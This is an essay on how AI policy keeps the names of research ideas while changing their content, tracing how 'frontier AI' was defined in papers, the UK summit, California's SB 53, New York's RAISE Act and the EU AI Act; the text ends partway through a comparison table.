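# When AI policy adopts the name of an idea but changes its content

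## How strategic ideas about AI enter policy

Policy on advanced AI borrows much of its vocabulary from research. Academics, think tanks and AI developers publish proposals about which systems are dangerous and what their makers should be required to do. Governments write some of these proposals into declarations, codes and laws. In the process, officials and companies often keep the name of an idea but change what it means or requires.

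The UK government adopted the term "frontier AI" but changed its meaning. In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, used the term for highly capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A few months later, while preparing its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This definition replaced the danger criterion with a comparison to other models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a forum post from the months before the summit, points out a practical consequence of such differences. A future model that is powerful by 2023 standards but behind its competitors at release would still meet Anderljung and colleagues' definition,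 but not one that covers only the most cutting-edge models of the moment.

An idea's *label* is the name or phrase people know it by, here "frontier AI". Its *substance* is what it requires or claims, and the purpose this serves. A *component* is a part of the substance that a reader can check separately. The 2023 paper's definition, for example, has one component about capability and another about danger. *Fidelity* is the degree to which an adopted version keeps the original substance, and *altered adoption* is uptake that changes, drops or replaces part of it. The UK definition is an altered adoption because it keeps the label and most of the capability component but leaves out the danger component. This makes the UK category wider in one respect, since a model need not be dangerous to belong to it. An altered adoption is not necessarily worse than the original. Some alterations are *dilutions*,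 which make a requirement weaker, narrower or optional, but drafters may also repair a proposal that would not have worked as written.

People choose labels partly for reasons that have little to do with substance. The forum post advises readers who talk to policymakers to pick a term that fits the systems they have in mind and has no needlessly bad connotations for the audience. "Frontier" works well in Washington, where it recalls Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a more recent science bill, the Endless Frontier Act. "Superintelligence" is a poor choice because it sounds like science fiction to many people. A label with appealing connotations can spread among people who have never read its definition. The label can also change while the idea stays much the same. For example, the post suggests that "highly capable foundation model" could replace "frontier AI" with little change in meaning for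 policymakers who know "foundation model" from the EU's AI Act.

### From paper to practice

An idea usually starts in a paper or report from a research institute, a university group or the staff of an AI developer. These authors have room to define their terms and explain why each requirement is there.

Company policies and summit declarations tend to come next. Developers write the policies, often before any law requires them to, while officials negotiate the declarations and must find wording that every signatory will accept. The term "frontier" reached this stage in July 2023, the same month Anderljung and colleagues published their paper. That month, the White House used the term in its document on voluntary commitments by AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

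Drafters then turn the idea into a bill or a code. They may be civil servants, legislators' staff or, in the EU, officials of the European Commission's AI Office and the outside experts it appoints. Government AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and give technical advice. At this point definitions begin to have legal effects. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, distinguishes statutory definitions that limit a word's ordinary meaning, extend it, expressly exclude some readings of it, or mix these approaches. A drafter who narrows a definition changes who must comply while keeping the same term. Legislators can change the text further before they adopt it.

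A policy's substance keeps changing after that vote, as developers decide how to comply and regulators decide what to enforce. Courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their widely shared ordinary meaning, so the Institute for Law & AI warns that a judge may not understand "frontier AI" as the experts who coined it did. Advances in technology can also change what a fixed text covers. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries. The term stayed the same, but for long stretches the threshold no longer picked out the machines the policy was meant to restrict.

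### How officials use research

Strategic ideas about AI can enter policy in several ways, and research driving policy is only one of them. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) describes seven models of how policymakers use research. In one, basic research leads to applied research, then to development and application, though Weiss thought this was rare in the social sciences. In the problem-solving model, officials who agree on a goal look for findings that help them choose the means. In the interactive model, researchers are one group among the journalists, planners, politicians and interest groups who try to make sense of a problem together. In the political model, people who have already taken a stand use research to support it. In the tactical model, the findings hardly matter: an agency may point to the existence of a study to deflect criticism, or ally itself with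 well-known researchers to gain prestige. In the enlightenment model, concepts and perspectives from research gradually shape how people think about an issue. Finally, research may be one intellectual pursuit among many, subject to the same fashions as policy itself.

According to AcaWiki's summary of Weiss's article, Weiss called it "wildly optimistic" to expect commissioned studies to settle decisions. A study can do so only if the decision is well defined, the findings are clear and arrive while officials are still deciding, and no strong political interests oppose them. Weiss thought research influences policy mostly through enlightenment, a process that spreads wrong generalisations along with sound ones.

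Many writers work with a shorter list. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) credits its version to Weiss, Sandra Nutley and Huw Davies. It includes *instrumental* use, where officials apply research directly to a decision; *conceptual* use, where research influences how they think about a problem; and *symbolic* use, where people cite research to justify a position. Symbolic use covers both the political and the tactical models, which obscures a difference that matters for AI policy. A minister who quotes a finding at least relies on its content, unlike one who attaches a respected name to an unrelated programme.

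An instrumental example comes from California. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, a group of experts he had asked for advice published a report on frontier AI policy in June 2025. It recommended, among other things, more transparency about developers' safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. State senator Scott Wiener then amended a pending bill, SB 53, to follow those recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September.

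Conceptual use is harder to date. A review by the Institute for Law & AI observes that the 2023 summit took "frontier AI models" as its central category and that the EU's AI Act gives a similar place to "general-purpose AI". Both choices reflect the idea that the most capable general models deserve their own treatment, apart from rules for particular uses such as hiring or medical devices. Researchers had argued for this, but neither choice resulted from a single study. The same review cites Krafft and colleagues, who found that policymakers favour definitions of AI that emphasise human-like performance, while AI researchers more often define it by technical function. They suggest that the policymakers' choice may turn their attention towards future threats.

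A 2021 dispute over the EU's draft AI Act is an example of symbolic use, because a study's name gave authority to a claim that its own researchers rejected. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft act, took figures from a cost study for the European Commission and argued that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels institute that had worked on the study, replied that the think tank had misread their figures.

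These types overlap, as the William T. Grant Foundation stresses. The California report changed a bill, but it may also have given the governor, who had vetoed a stricter bill, a respectable reason to sign. A reader of the documents alone often cannot tell which motive counted for more.

### What citation counts record

Funders want evidence that the research they pay for makes a difference. Szomszor and Adie, in *Overton* (2022), link this to growing demands for accountability and to the recognition that academic citations show influence only inside academia. UK universities submit case studies of their impact to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, and 20% of those from 2014 fell under the topic of informing government policy. A citation in a policy document is attractive evidence for such a case study. Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues note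 in *Does citation matter?* (2018) that supporters of counting these citations consider it less subjective and less burdensome than asking researchers to recall their own influence, particularly if software can do the counting. AI governance institutes have the same incentive, and perhaps a stronger one, since much of their work aims to change policy.

Overton, a database that opened in 2019, does this counting on a large scale. Its software crawls the websites of selected governments, intergovernmental organisations, think tanks and charities. It looks in each document for text that resembles references and extracts elements such as the title, source and year. It then searches for these elements in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, to find the work's DOI (a permanent identifier). It also compares them with Overton's own index to find references to other policy documents. A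 researcher can then look up how many documents refer to a given paper.

Szomszor and Adie (Adie works for Overton) found that policy citation counts from Overton's database agree with what researchers report to UK funders and, in some disciplines, correlate with expert reviewers' scores for impact. But the database's coverage is uneven. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 17.5 million documents in the database as of June 2025 and found scholarly references in 7.7% of them. The share was 4.7% for government documents, 20.9% for documents from intergovernmental organisations and 31.0% for documents from think tanks. A paper on AI can therefore collect a fair number of "policy citations" from think tanks before any government has acted on it. Overton's *Three things we've learned about policy citations* acknowledges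 that some of these documents are arguably not policy, and describes citations as "one narrow measure of evidence use".

The software also misses some references. Murat and colleagues point out that it works best on Western reference styles and has trouble with works that lack a DOI. This limits its usefulness in AI governance, where many ideas first appear in institute reports and forum posts. Overton can catch a reference to a report if it has indexed the report itself as a policy document, but it will usually miss a reference to a blog post.

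Even a complete count of citations would not show how each source was used. Newson and colleagues read 86 documents on childhood obesity that government agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales produced between 2000 and 2015. One plan described how its programme was adapted from an existing one and cited the research behind it, which is instrumental use that anyone can verify. The same plan cited a 1988 study on parents' role in children's health, but Newson and colleagues could not establish whether the study had influenced the programme or only supported the argument for it. They found it very difficult to separate symbolic from instrumental use, and impossible to detect conceptual use from the documents alone. Some research left no trace in the references because officials quoted findings without a source or cited only a review that summarised them. The study covered one policy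 area in one state, and a single researcher did the coding, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the difficulty of inferring a motive from a citation surely does.

Distel, Grimpe and Poetz (2026), in *From evidence to impact*, found a similar pattern in medical guidelines on diabetes. Two practices were widespread: "hidden citations", which credit research in the text without a formal reference, and "token citations", which give a formal reference but no credit in the text. Hidden citations were associated with impact on patients and caregivers, and token citations with impact among scientists. If AI policy is similar, a count of its formal references will partly reflect academic standing.

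Software can compare the content of research and policy documents as well as count references, but so far it has measured relevance rather than fidelity to the source. In *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents*, Mokarrama and Alhoori (2025) used language models to represent the meaning of research articles and the policy documents that cite them as numbers, then measured how similar these were. They concluded that the cited research was mostly relevant to the documents. Relevance is a much weaker property than fidelity, because two texts that define "frontier AI" differently still discuss the same subject in much the same vocabulary and would probably be rated as similar.

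A ministry that cites Anderljung and colleagues but defines frontier AI in its own way adds one to their citation count, while a legislature that adopts their danger-based definition under another name and without a footnote adds nothing. Finding out whether a policy kept an idea or only its name requires comparing the policy with the original text component by component, which several scoring methods try to make systematic.

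## What has to survive for an idea to count as adopted

Before comparing a policy with the proposal behind it, a reader has to write down what the proposal required and why. A policy has adopted an idea if it keeps the idea's *essential components*, the ones the idea needs to serve its purpose. The other components and the label can change or disappear.

Suppose a research institute publishes a paper proposing "release audits" for advanced AI models. The paper gives their purpose as stopping a dangerous model from reaching the public on its developer's word alone. It sets six requirements:

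- The rules cover any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- An organisation that the developer neither owns nor pays tests the model.
- The tester checks whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.
- The tester has 60 days to do this before release.
- If the tester finds a serious danger, the developer may not release the model until it has fixed the problem.
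- The tester publishes a summary of the results.

To find the essential components, the reader removes them one at a time and asks whether the rest would still serve the purpose. The power to hold up a release is essential, because without it a developer could put out a model that had failed its audit. The summary is probably not essential, because an unpublished audit can still stop a dangerous model. It becomes essential, though, if no regulator receives the results, since nobody else would then know whether the developer had obeyed. Enough time for the tester to do the work is also essential, but the 60-day figure is only one way to secure it, since 50 days might do.

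The idea's purpose has to be identified first, because the removal test depends on it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) follow this order in *What Is AI Safety?* They begin with two purposes for the concept of AI safety, which are to explain what the field's central research programmes have in common and to help reduce harm from AI. They then judge rival definitions against both purposes and conclude that AI safety should cover any research aimed at preventing or reducing such harm, including work on bias and privacy. They want the best concept, whereas someone tracing how a policy adopted an idea must take the purpose from the original text, even if a better one is available.

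Harding and Kirk-Giannini also distinguish the *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, from the *operative* concept, which determines how they apply the word. Many AI safety researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but they treat work on bias as marginal. Officials may do the same, so a definition at the front of a policy is only partial evidence of what the policy covers.

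### Label and substance

A policy can keep or drop the label and the substance independently, which gives four combinations. The table shows a hypothetical policy for each.

| | Substance kept | Substance dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Label kept** | A law requires "release audits" by outside testers who can hold up a release. | A ministry launches "release audits", in which developers fill in a questionnaire about their own models after release. |
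| **Label dropped** | A law requires "pre-market model assessment", with the same testers, timing and power to hold up a release. | A law requires watermarks on AI-generated images. Its explanatory notes cite the paper on release audits. |

A search of government websites for "release audit" will find the questionnaire but miss the pre-market assessment. Anyone counting citations will credit the paper with the watermarking law. Most real policies don't fit neatly into one column, because drafters usually keep some components and change others.

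### Kinds of alteration

*Narrowing* reduces who or what a requirement covers, for example by raising the threshold for release audits to 10^27 operations. *Widening* extends the coverage, perhaps to every chatbot on the market. *Weakening* keeps the coverage but reduces what is required, for example by changing "must" to "should" or 60 days to ten. *Substitution* replaces one component with another, such as an outside tester with the developer's own staff. *Renaming* changes only the label. *Withdrawal* is the later removal of a component the adopter had accepted. A legislature might pass the full proposal and, two years later, repeal the power to hold up releases, so a judgment about fidelity should state the date it applies to.

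Narrowing or weakening an idea dilutes it. Widening it can have a similar effect in practice, since a handful of testers who must examine thousands of chatbots will examine each one less thoroughly. Substituting one part of the idea for something else may or may not dilute it. For example, if a regulator picks the tester and the developer pays, the tester may be as independent as the paper intended.

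Widening also has an honest form and one that looks dishonest, and political scientists have studied both. *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (Sartori, 1970) is concerned with scholars who applied Western political terms to a rapidly growing number of countries. There were about 80 states in 1946, and Sartori expected 150 before long. The paper uses a standard distinction from logic between a term's *extension*, the set of things it applies to, and its *intension*, the set of properties something must have for the term to apply. Normally a term with fewer defining properties covers more things. Sartori borrows an example from the sociologist Neil Smelser: "civil service" presupposes a modern state, "administration" presupposes less, and "staff" fits almost any political arrangement. A scholar who moves from "civil service" to "staff" drops some defining properties to cover more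 cases, but the remaining properties are still precise.

In *conceptual stretching*, a scholar tries to cover more cases without giving anything up, by keeping the term and letting its defining properties blur. Sartori illustrates the problem with "group" in the political science of the 1950s. Theorists of group politics never explained what was not a group, so the term applied to everything and their theory could not guide research. Sartori proposes that users of any concept, however broad, must at least be able to say what it excludes.

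A ministry that deletes "outside" from the definition of a release audit has widened the term openly, and anyone who compares the two definitions will notice. If it keeps the words "independent tester" but accepts a developer's subsidiary as independent, it has stretched the term. The definitions still match, and only the list of approved testers shows the change. Different definitions can also cover the same things. One law may define an independent tester as an organisation with no financial ties to the developer, and another as any organisation on a government list. Both may cover the same five organisations at first, then diverge as soon as a minister adds a sixth to the list. A careful comparison therefore includes both the defining properties and the things covered.

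Sartori also insisted that classification comes before measurement: "We cannot measure unless we know first what it is that we are measuring." Anyone scoring a policy for fidelity has to settle the list of components first.

### When a revision changes the subject

Philosophers have long disputed how far someone can revise a concept before it becomes a different one. Rudolf Carnap recommended *explication*, which replaces an everyday concept with a more precise counterpart. In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected that this changes the subject rather than solving a typical philosophical problem. *Changing the Subject* (Sundell 2020) discusses a version of the objection in which someone asks about one kind of thing, receives an answer about another, and so still has no answer to the question. The institute in the example could make the same complaint, because it asked how to stop dangerous models from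 reaching the public and the ministry responded with a questionnaire.

The dispute now belongs to *conceptual engineering*, the branch of philosophy that assesses and tries to improve concepts. In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, Cappelen replies to Strawson that a topic can stay the same while the things a word picks out change. People who apply "family" to different sets of households can still disagree about families, and the disagreement matters to how they live. Cappelen argues that a topic stays the same through a continuous history in which later uses of the word grow out of earlier ones, even if no core of meaning survives throughout. Whether two people are discussing the same topic also depends partly on what they accept in conversation and on the interests of whoever is interpreting them.

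Other philosophers look for continuity in what a concept is for. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, suggests that the functional role of some social concepts can justify calling a revision an improvement rather than a replacement. Cappelen disagrees, because people sometimes revise a concept to change its function.

Belleri, in *'You're changing the subject'*, argues that neither approach can settle the matter, because each lets the critic choose a stricter description. On a broad description, the function of the concept of marriage is to classify unions between consenting adults who take on certain commitments, and this has stayed the same as the law has changed. A narrower description adds that until the late twentieth century the concept classified unions within a patriarchal system that recognised only heterosexual couples, so its function has changed. Both descriptions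 are legitimate, so the two sides reach a standoff.

The same manoeuvre can be applied to the purpose of a policy proposal. The questionnaire may qualify if release audits exist "to make AI safer", but it clearly does not if they exist to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public on its developer's word alone.

Cappelen's account plausibly describes why people still treat a much-altered policy as the same policy, but it is too lenient as a test of adoption. The questionnaire would pass that test, because it grew out of the paper and has the same name, and everyone involved would say it concerned release audits. *The Old Problem Problem* (2026) separates Strawson's objection from a deeper one, that a revised concept may keep the subject without solving the original problem. The article contends that Strawson's objection has lacked a fully satisfactory answer for over sixty years, and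 responds to both objections. The deeper objection matters more in policy, since officials can stay on the topic of release audits for years without stopping any dangerous models.

Purpose is therefore the better test, and Belleri's standoff threatens it less in policy than in philosophy. Many concepts, as Belleri notes, have no designer whose intentions could fix their function, but a policy proposal does, and its designers have usually written down what it is for. Readers still have some choice in how to word that purpose, but they have good reason to prefer the description in the text to a broader or narrower one that someone supplies later.

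### Hard cases

Sometimes the original is too vague to compare with anything. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) contrasts a *concept*, a general idea that most people accept in the abstract, with a *conception*, a detailed interpretation of it. Nearly everyone values justice, for example, but social groups hold different conceptions of it. A paper that only calls for "meaningful outside scrutiny" of AI offers a concept. One government might respond with an inspectorate and another with a complaints form without either contradicting the paper. Under Sartori's requirement, if the paper excludes nothing, nobody can judge fidelity to it. If it at least excludes developers assessing themselves, that exclusion is a component a reader can check. An adopter who fills in what the author left open specifies the idea without altering it.

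Authors may also disagree about what an idea is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini show how widely researchers differ over "AI safety". An influential 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues was about unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described the AI safety problem as a possible threat to human survival or a cause of permanent human disempowerment. Others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, which would leave out much of its philosophical and governance work. A government programme that funds only research on catastrophic risks would be faithful to one of these views but would narrow another. The reader has to choose and name a *baseline*, the version of the idea to compare the policy with. The natural choice is the version cited in the policy's own documents, if they cite one. Where several versions have an equal claim, it is better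 to report a verdict for each than to average them. When a paper's co-authors disagree, the baseline is the text they all signed, and it does not settle questions which that text leaves open.

An author's endorsement of an altered version is harder to interpret. Suppose the institute's lead researcher praises a law under which developers pay for their own audits but a regulator chooses the tester. The researcher may believe that this protects the tester's independence equally well, which is an argument about which components are essential that others can check against the reasons in the paper. The researcher may instead have changed their mind, in which case the law matches their current view but not the published one. Or they may prefer a partial audit to none, which bears on whether the law is worth having but not on how faithful it is to the paper. Authors who need to show funders that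 their work has influenced policy also have a reason to endorse an altered version. An endorsement can therefore provide a new baseline or a useful argument, but it cannot change what the original text required.

The last difficulty is that many small changes can add up to a large one. Say the first draft of a law gives testers 60 days, the second gives them 45, the third 30 and the fourth 14, and the final text grants "a reasonable period where practicable". A committee that compares each draft only with the one before may never see a serious change, even though the final text no longer entitles testers to any time.

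*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar drift in AI research on how well models cope with corrupted inputs. Early researchers proposed safety measures that corrected for a model's general capability, but later work moved towards measures that follow capability more closely. The remedy is to compare every version with the baseline as well as with its predecessor. There may be no exact point at which the idea was lost, but in the case of the law, the essential component, adequate time, was in danger by the fourth draft and had gone by the last.

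### Is "substance" just what the author wanted?

A sceptic might say that an idea's substance is only whatever its author wishes the government had adopted. An institute that got five of its six requirements adopted can claim that the sixth was the essential one, while an institute that got only one adopted, and needs a success to report, can claim that the essential one got through. As the example of marriage shows, either institute only has to describe the proposal's purpose a little more narrowly or broadly to make its claim.

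It is best to identify the essential components from the original text before looking at the policy. The reader chooses a dated version of the proposal, copies out its stated purpose, and lists its components with the passage that supports each. A component counts as essential only if the text gives a reason that connects it to the purpose. Ideally, someone who does not know what the government did draws up the list, and a second person does the same independently. This makes it harder for an author to call a component essential just because the policy left it out. If the paper mentioned a published summary in one sentence and did not justify it, a law that omits the summary makes only a minor change.

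This does not fully answer the objection. Many papers do not rank their requirements, and authors leave out things they consider obvious. The paper on release audits never says that the tester must have access to the model, although no audit could work without it. And few people who know enough about AI policy to make such a list will not know how a well-known proposal fared. Still, the objection is much weaker against a list made beforehand than against one made afterwards. When two readers' lists differ, each can point to the passage that led them to include or omit a component, and others can decide who read it better.

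### Decoupling, ethics washing and safetywashing

A policy can reproduce every component of an idea and still have little effect. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain how this happens. Schools, hospitals and companies adopt the departments, programmes and procedures that society considers proper because this brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not it helps their work. When these structures conflict with practical demands, the organisation *decouples* them from the work itself. It keeps the structures, lets staff work as circumstances require and avoids inspecting the results too closely. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals commit to treating patients rather than curing them, and try to ignore information about cure rates.

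A regulator could decouple release audits in this way if it approved testers, received their reports on time and never asked whether they had managed to test anything. The law would still match the paper exactly. To detect the gap, a reader would need evidence of practice, such as inspection records or interviews with testers. Such evidence may be hard to get. Meyer and Rowan argue that both the organisation and its outside overseers tend to avoid close evaluation. People inside and outside a decoupled organisation generally assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". Staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things function.

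*Ethics washing*, by contrast, is an accusation. Critics use the term for companies or governments that publish ethical principles or appoint advisory boards to look responsible or fend off binding rules, while carrying on much as before. To support the charge, a critic needs evidence of motive as well as evidence that little has changed.

*Safetywashing* is closer to altered adoption, because it means labelling work "safety" when it lacks the corresponding substance. Ren and colleagues use the term for cases where people mistake a technique for safety research although it improves a model's safety no more than its other properties. To find where this could happen, they tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. They scored 26 chat models on capability, using 12 benchmarks of skills such as reasoning and mathematics, and calculated how closely the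 models' rankings on various safety benchmarks followed those scores. For MT-Bench, a common test of alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%, higher than the average correlation of 67.5% among the capability benchmarks themselves. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a better alignment score and present this as progress on safety. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) did not have this weakness, because more capable models tended to do somewhat worse on them.

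The study also contains an example of one label with two meanings. Researchers call a model well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One measure of this, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy on a language benchmark, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5%. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second quantity that shrinks as a model becomes highly accurate, so a more accurate model can get a better score without being any better at judging its own uncertainty. The score may still be useful for comparing techniques on a single model, but Ren and colleagues consider it highly misleading for comparisons between models, and a researcher could easily use it that way in good faith.

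They identify three sources of safetywashing, some more deliberate than others. Companies may portray capability advances as safety progress to improve their image. Researchers may describe their work in terms of safety to attract grants. A paper may also pass as safety research simply because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) focuses on the effect, warning that organisations which present capability work as safety work may mislead others about how much they have reduced the risks.

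Ren and colleagues relate the problem to the *jangle fallacy*, the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. Altered adoption can lead to the reverse mistake of thinking that two policies are alike because they share a name. A reader can establish that an adoption is altered by checking its components in the documents. An accusation of washing also requires evidence of intent, such as drafting notes or correspondence, because a component can go missing through deceit, a bargain between ministries or a drafter's misunderstanding.

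## Frontier AI: one term, several definitions

Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have defined "frontier AI" in three main ways: by how dangerous a model could be, by how capable it is compared with other models, and by how much computing power its developer used to train it. The differences seemed minor at first because most people expected the same models to rank highest on all three measures. By late 2026 that was no longer a safe assumption, so the choice of definition determines which models a law covers.

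### The definitions of 2023

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models by the dangerous capabilities they could have, such as helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks or evading human control. The definition covers potential capabilities because many of the precautions they proposed have to begin before anyone has tested the model. They left out narrow systems, such as a program that only designs toxic compounds, and suggested more targeted rules for those.

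The paper quotes a slightly older, comparative definition in a footnote. Toby Shevlane and colleagues had described frontier models as close to or beyond the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and different from them in scale, design or abilities. Some of the paper's authors preferred to define frontier development by its aim of producing new and broad capabilities. This would let a regulator tell which projects were in scope without first judging how dangerous a model might be.

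The four developers that founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 took the comparative approach, describing frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The wording comes from *Frontier AI* (2023), a Making Science Public blog post on the history of the term. Read strictly, this description covers only models more capable than any already available.

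The British government used both approaches within about two months. In September 2023 it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could severely threaten public safety and global security. Making Science Public found almost the same sentence in a July post by three of the paper's authors. For the Bletchley summit in November, the government switched to its "match or exceed" definition. The declaration that governments signed there also mentioned narrow systems with potentially harmful capabilities, which the 2023 paper had deliberately excluded.

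The summit definition is fairly close to Shevlane and colleagues' version, so it counts as an altered adoption only when compared with the 2023 paper. That paper is the natural baseline for the British government because the taskforce had used its authors' words.

### Did industry invent the term?

Shortly before the summit, Jack Stilgoe, an academic who works on responsible AI, complained that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda. Stilgoe said OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, replied that the first proper definition seemed to come from the July paper, which had a few OpenAI co-authors but was mostly other people's work.

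The claim about coinage is wrong, because Making Science Public found "frontier AI" in a China Daily report from March 2018, where it meant cutting-edge research. Ó hÉigeartaigh's reply is accurate but understates the industry's role. Of the paper's 24 authors, five had worked for or with OpenAI, two were at Google DeepMind, one was at Microsoft and one was at the research lab of the developer Cohere. Three of the six lead authors came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI also published the paper on its website and helped found the Frontier Model Forum later that month.

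These ties do not show that the definition served the companies' interests. The paper argues that self-regulation would probably not be enough and discusses requiring developers to obtain a licence, which few industries ask for. But licences can also protect established companies from new competitors, as the paper acknowledges.

Whoever coined the term, Stilgoe's objection is that a summit on frontier AI will spend its time on future catastrophes and neglect the harm that AI already does. Anderljung and colleagues had tried to guard against this by saying that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems and treat frontier regulation as one part of a wider set of policies. But when Stilgoe and others discussed policing, workers' rights and the climate, they did so at a fringe event the day before the Bletchley summit. In a 2024 article, Gina Helfrich urged people to reject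 the term altogether, partly because the image of a frontier recalls colonial conquest.

### Why laws use computing power

Neither approach is easy to write into law. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulation. Developers need to know before training whether the rules will apply, but nobody can reliably predict whether a planned model will be dangerous.

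An appendix to the paper therefore considers training compute as a proxy for danger. One option is to assume that any foundation model trained with more than a set number of operations could be dangerous, and the appendix gives 10^26 as an example. More compute tends to produce more capable models. Compute can also be measured objectively, and developers plan it in advance. Training at that scale would have cost roughly $100 million or more at 2023 prices, so a company that could afford it could probably also afford to comply. The appendix suggests the same figure for an initial exemption, so that small and academic developers would know they were not covered.

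They listed this as an option but made no definite recommendation, and they pointed out several weaknesses. Better algorithms would let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so the threshold might have to fall over time. Someone could further train a freely released model that fell just below the threshold, so releases of somewhat smaller models might need minimal rules too. The definition should also eventually consider features other than compute, such as the quality of the training data.

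The number spread faster than these qualifications. President Biden's executive order on AI used 10^26 for a reporting requirement in October 2023, and the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 also used it. The match alone does not show that the drafters took the number from the paper.

### The legal definitions

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by moving compute from the first stage of training to a later one.

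The act still refers to danger, but no longer uses it to determine which models are covered. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that legislators merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the risks this term covers, such as harm to at least 50 people, expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and a model's escape from its developer's control. Covered developers have duties concerning these risks, but a developer whose model poses the same risks and was trained with less compute has none under the act.

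The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in *California SB 53* (2025), which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed. The act also requires a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether the definitions should change.

SB 53 applies its stricter duties, including publishing a safety framework, only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This has some basis in the 2023 paper's aim of sparing developers with few resources. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, so a well-funded start-up with hardly any customers could train the most dangerous model in the world and face only the lighter duties.

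New York's RAISE Act originally dealt with this better. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that this covers more companies than a revenue test, because most AI developers do not yet have significant revenue. The original act also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one that keeps some of its abilities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a distilled version of a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the distillation cost at least $5 million.

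Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts that Hochul had signed the act on condition that lawmakers amend it. She approved the new text on 27 March 2026. The new text replaces the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amended act follows California on which models it covers. California's definition has no distillation clause, so New York seems to have dropped its own. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

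The definition in the EU's AI Act closely resembles the one from Bletchley, though the Act does not call its category "frontier". It places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it identifies mainly by capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, including any fine-tuning before release. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025.

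The United States has no federal equivalent, but a draft bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October 2026. It would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the draft as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, and doubts that it would be better than no bill, because it would override so much state law.

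### Four models under each definition

Four hypothetical foundation models show how far these definitions diverge. All are highly capable by the standards of 2023.

- The *large* model took 3 × 10^26 operations and $300 million of compute to train. Thorough tests have ruled out severe danger, and several competitors are better.
- The *small* model took 5 × 10^24 operations. It is well behind the leaders overall, but it can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon.
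- The *distilled* model has the same dangerous skill, which it learned from a model that meets every compute and cost threshold. Distillation took 6 × 10^24 operations and cost $6 million.
- The *leading* model took 8 × 10^25 operations and outperforms everything else on the market. Nobody has yet established whether it is dangerous.

| Definition | Large | Small | Distilled | Leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
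| Danger (2023 paper, UK taskforce) | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
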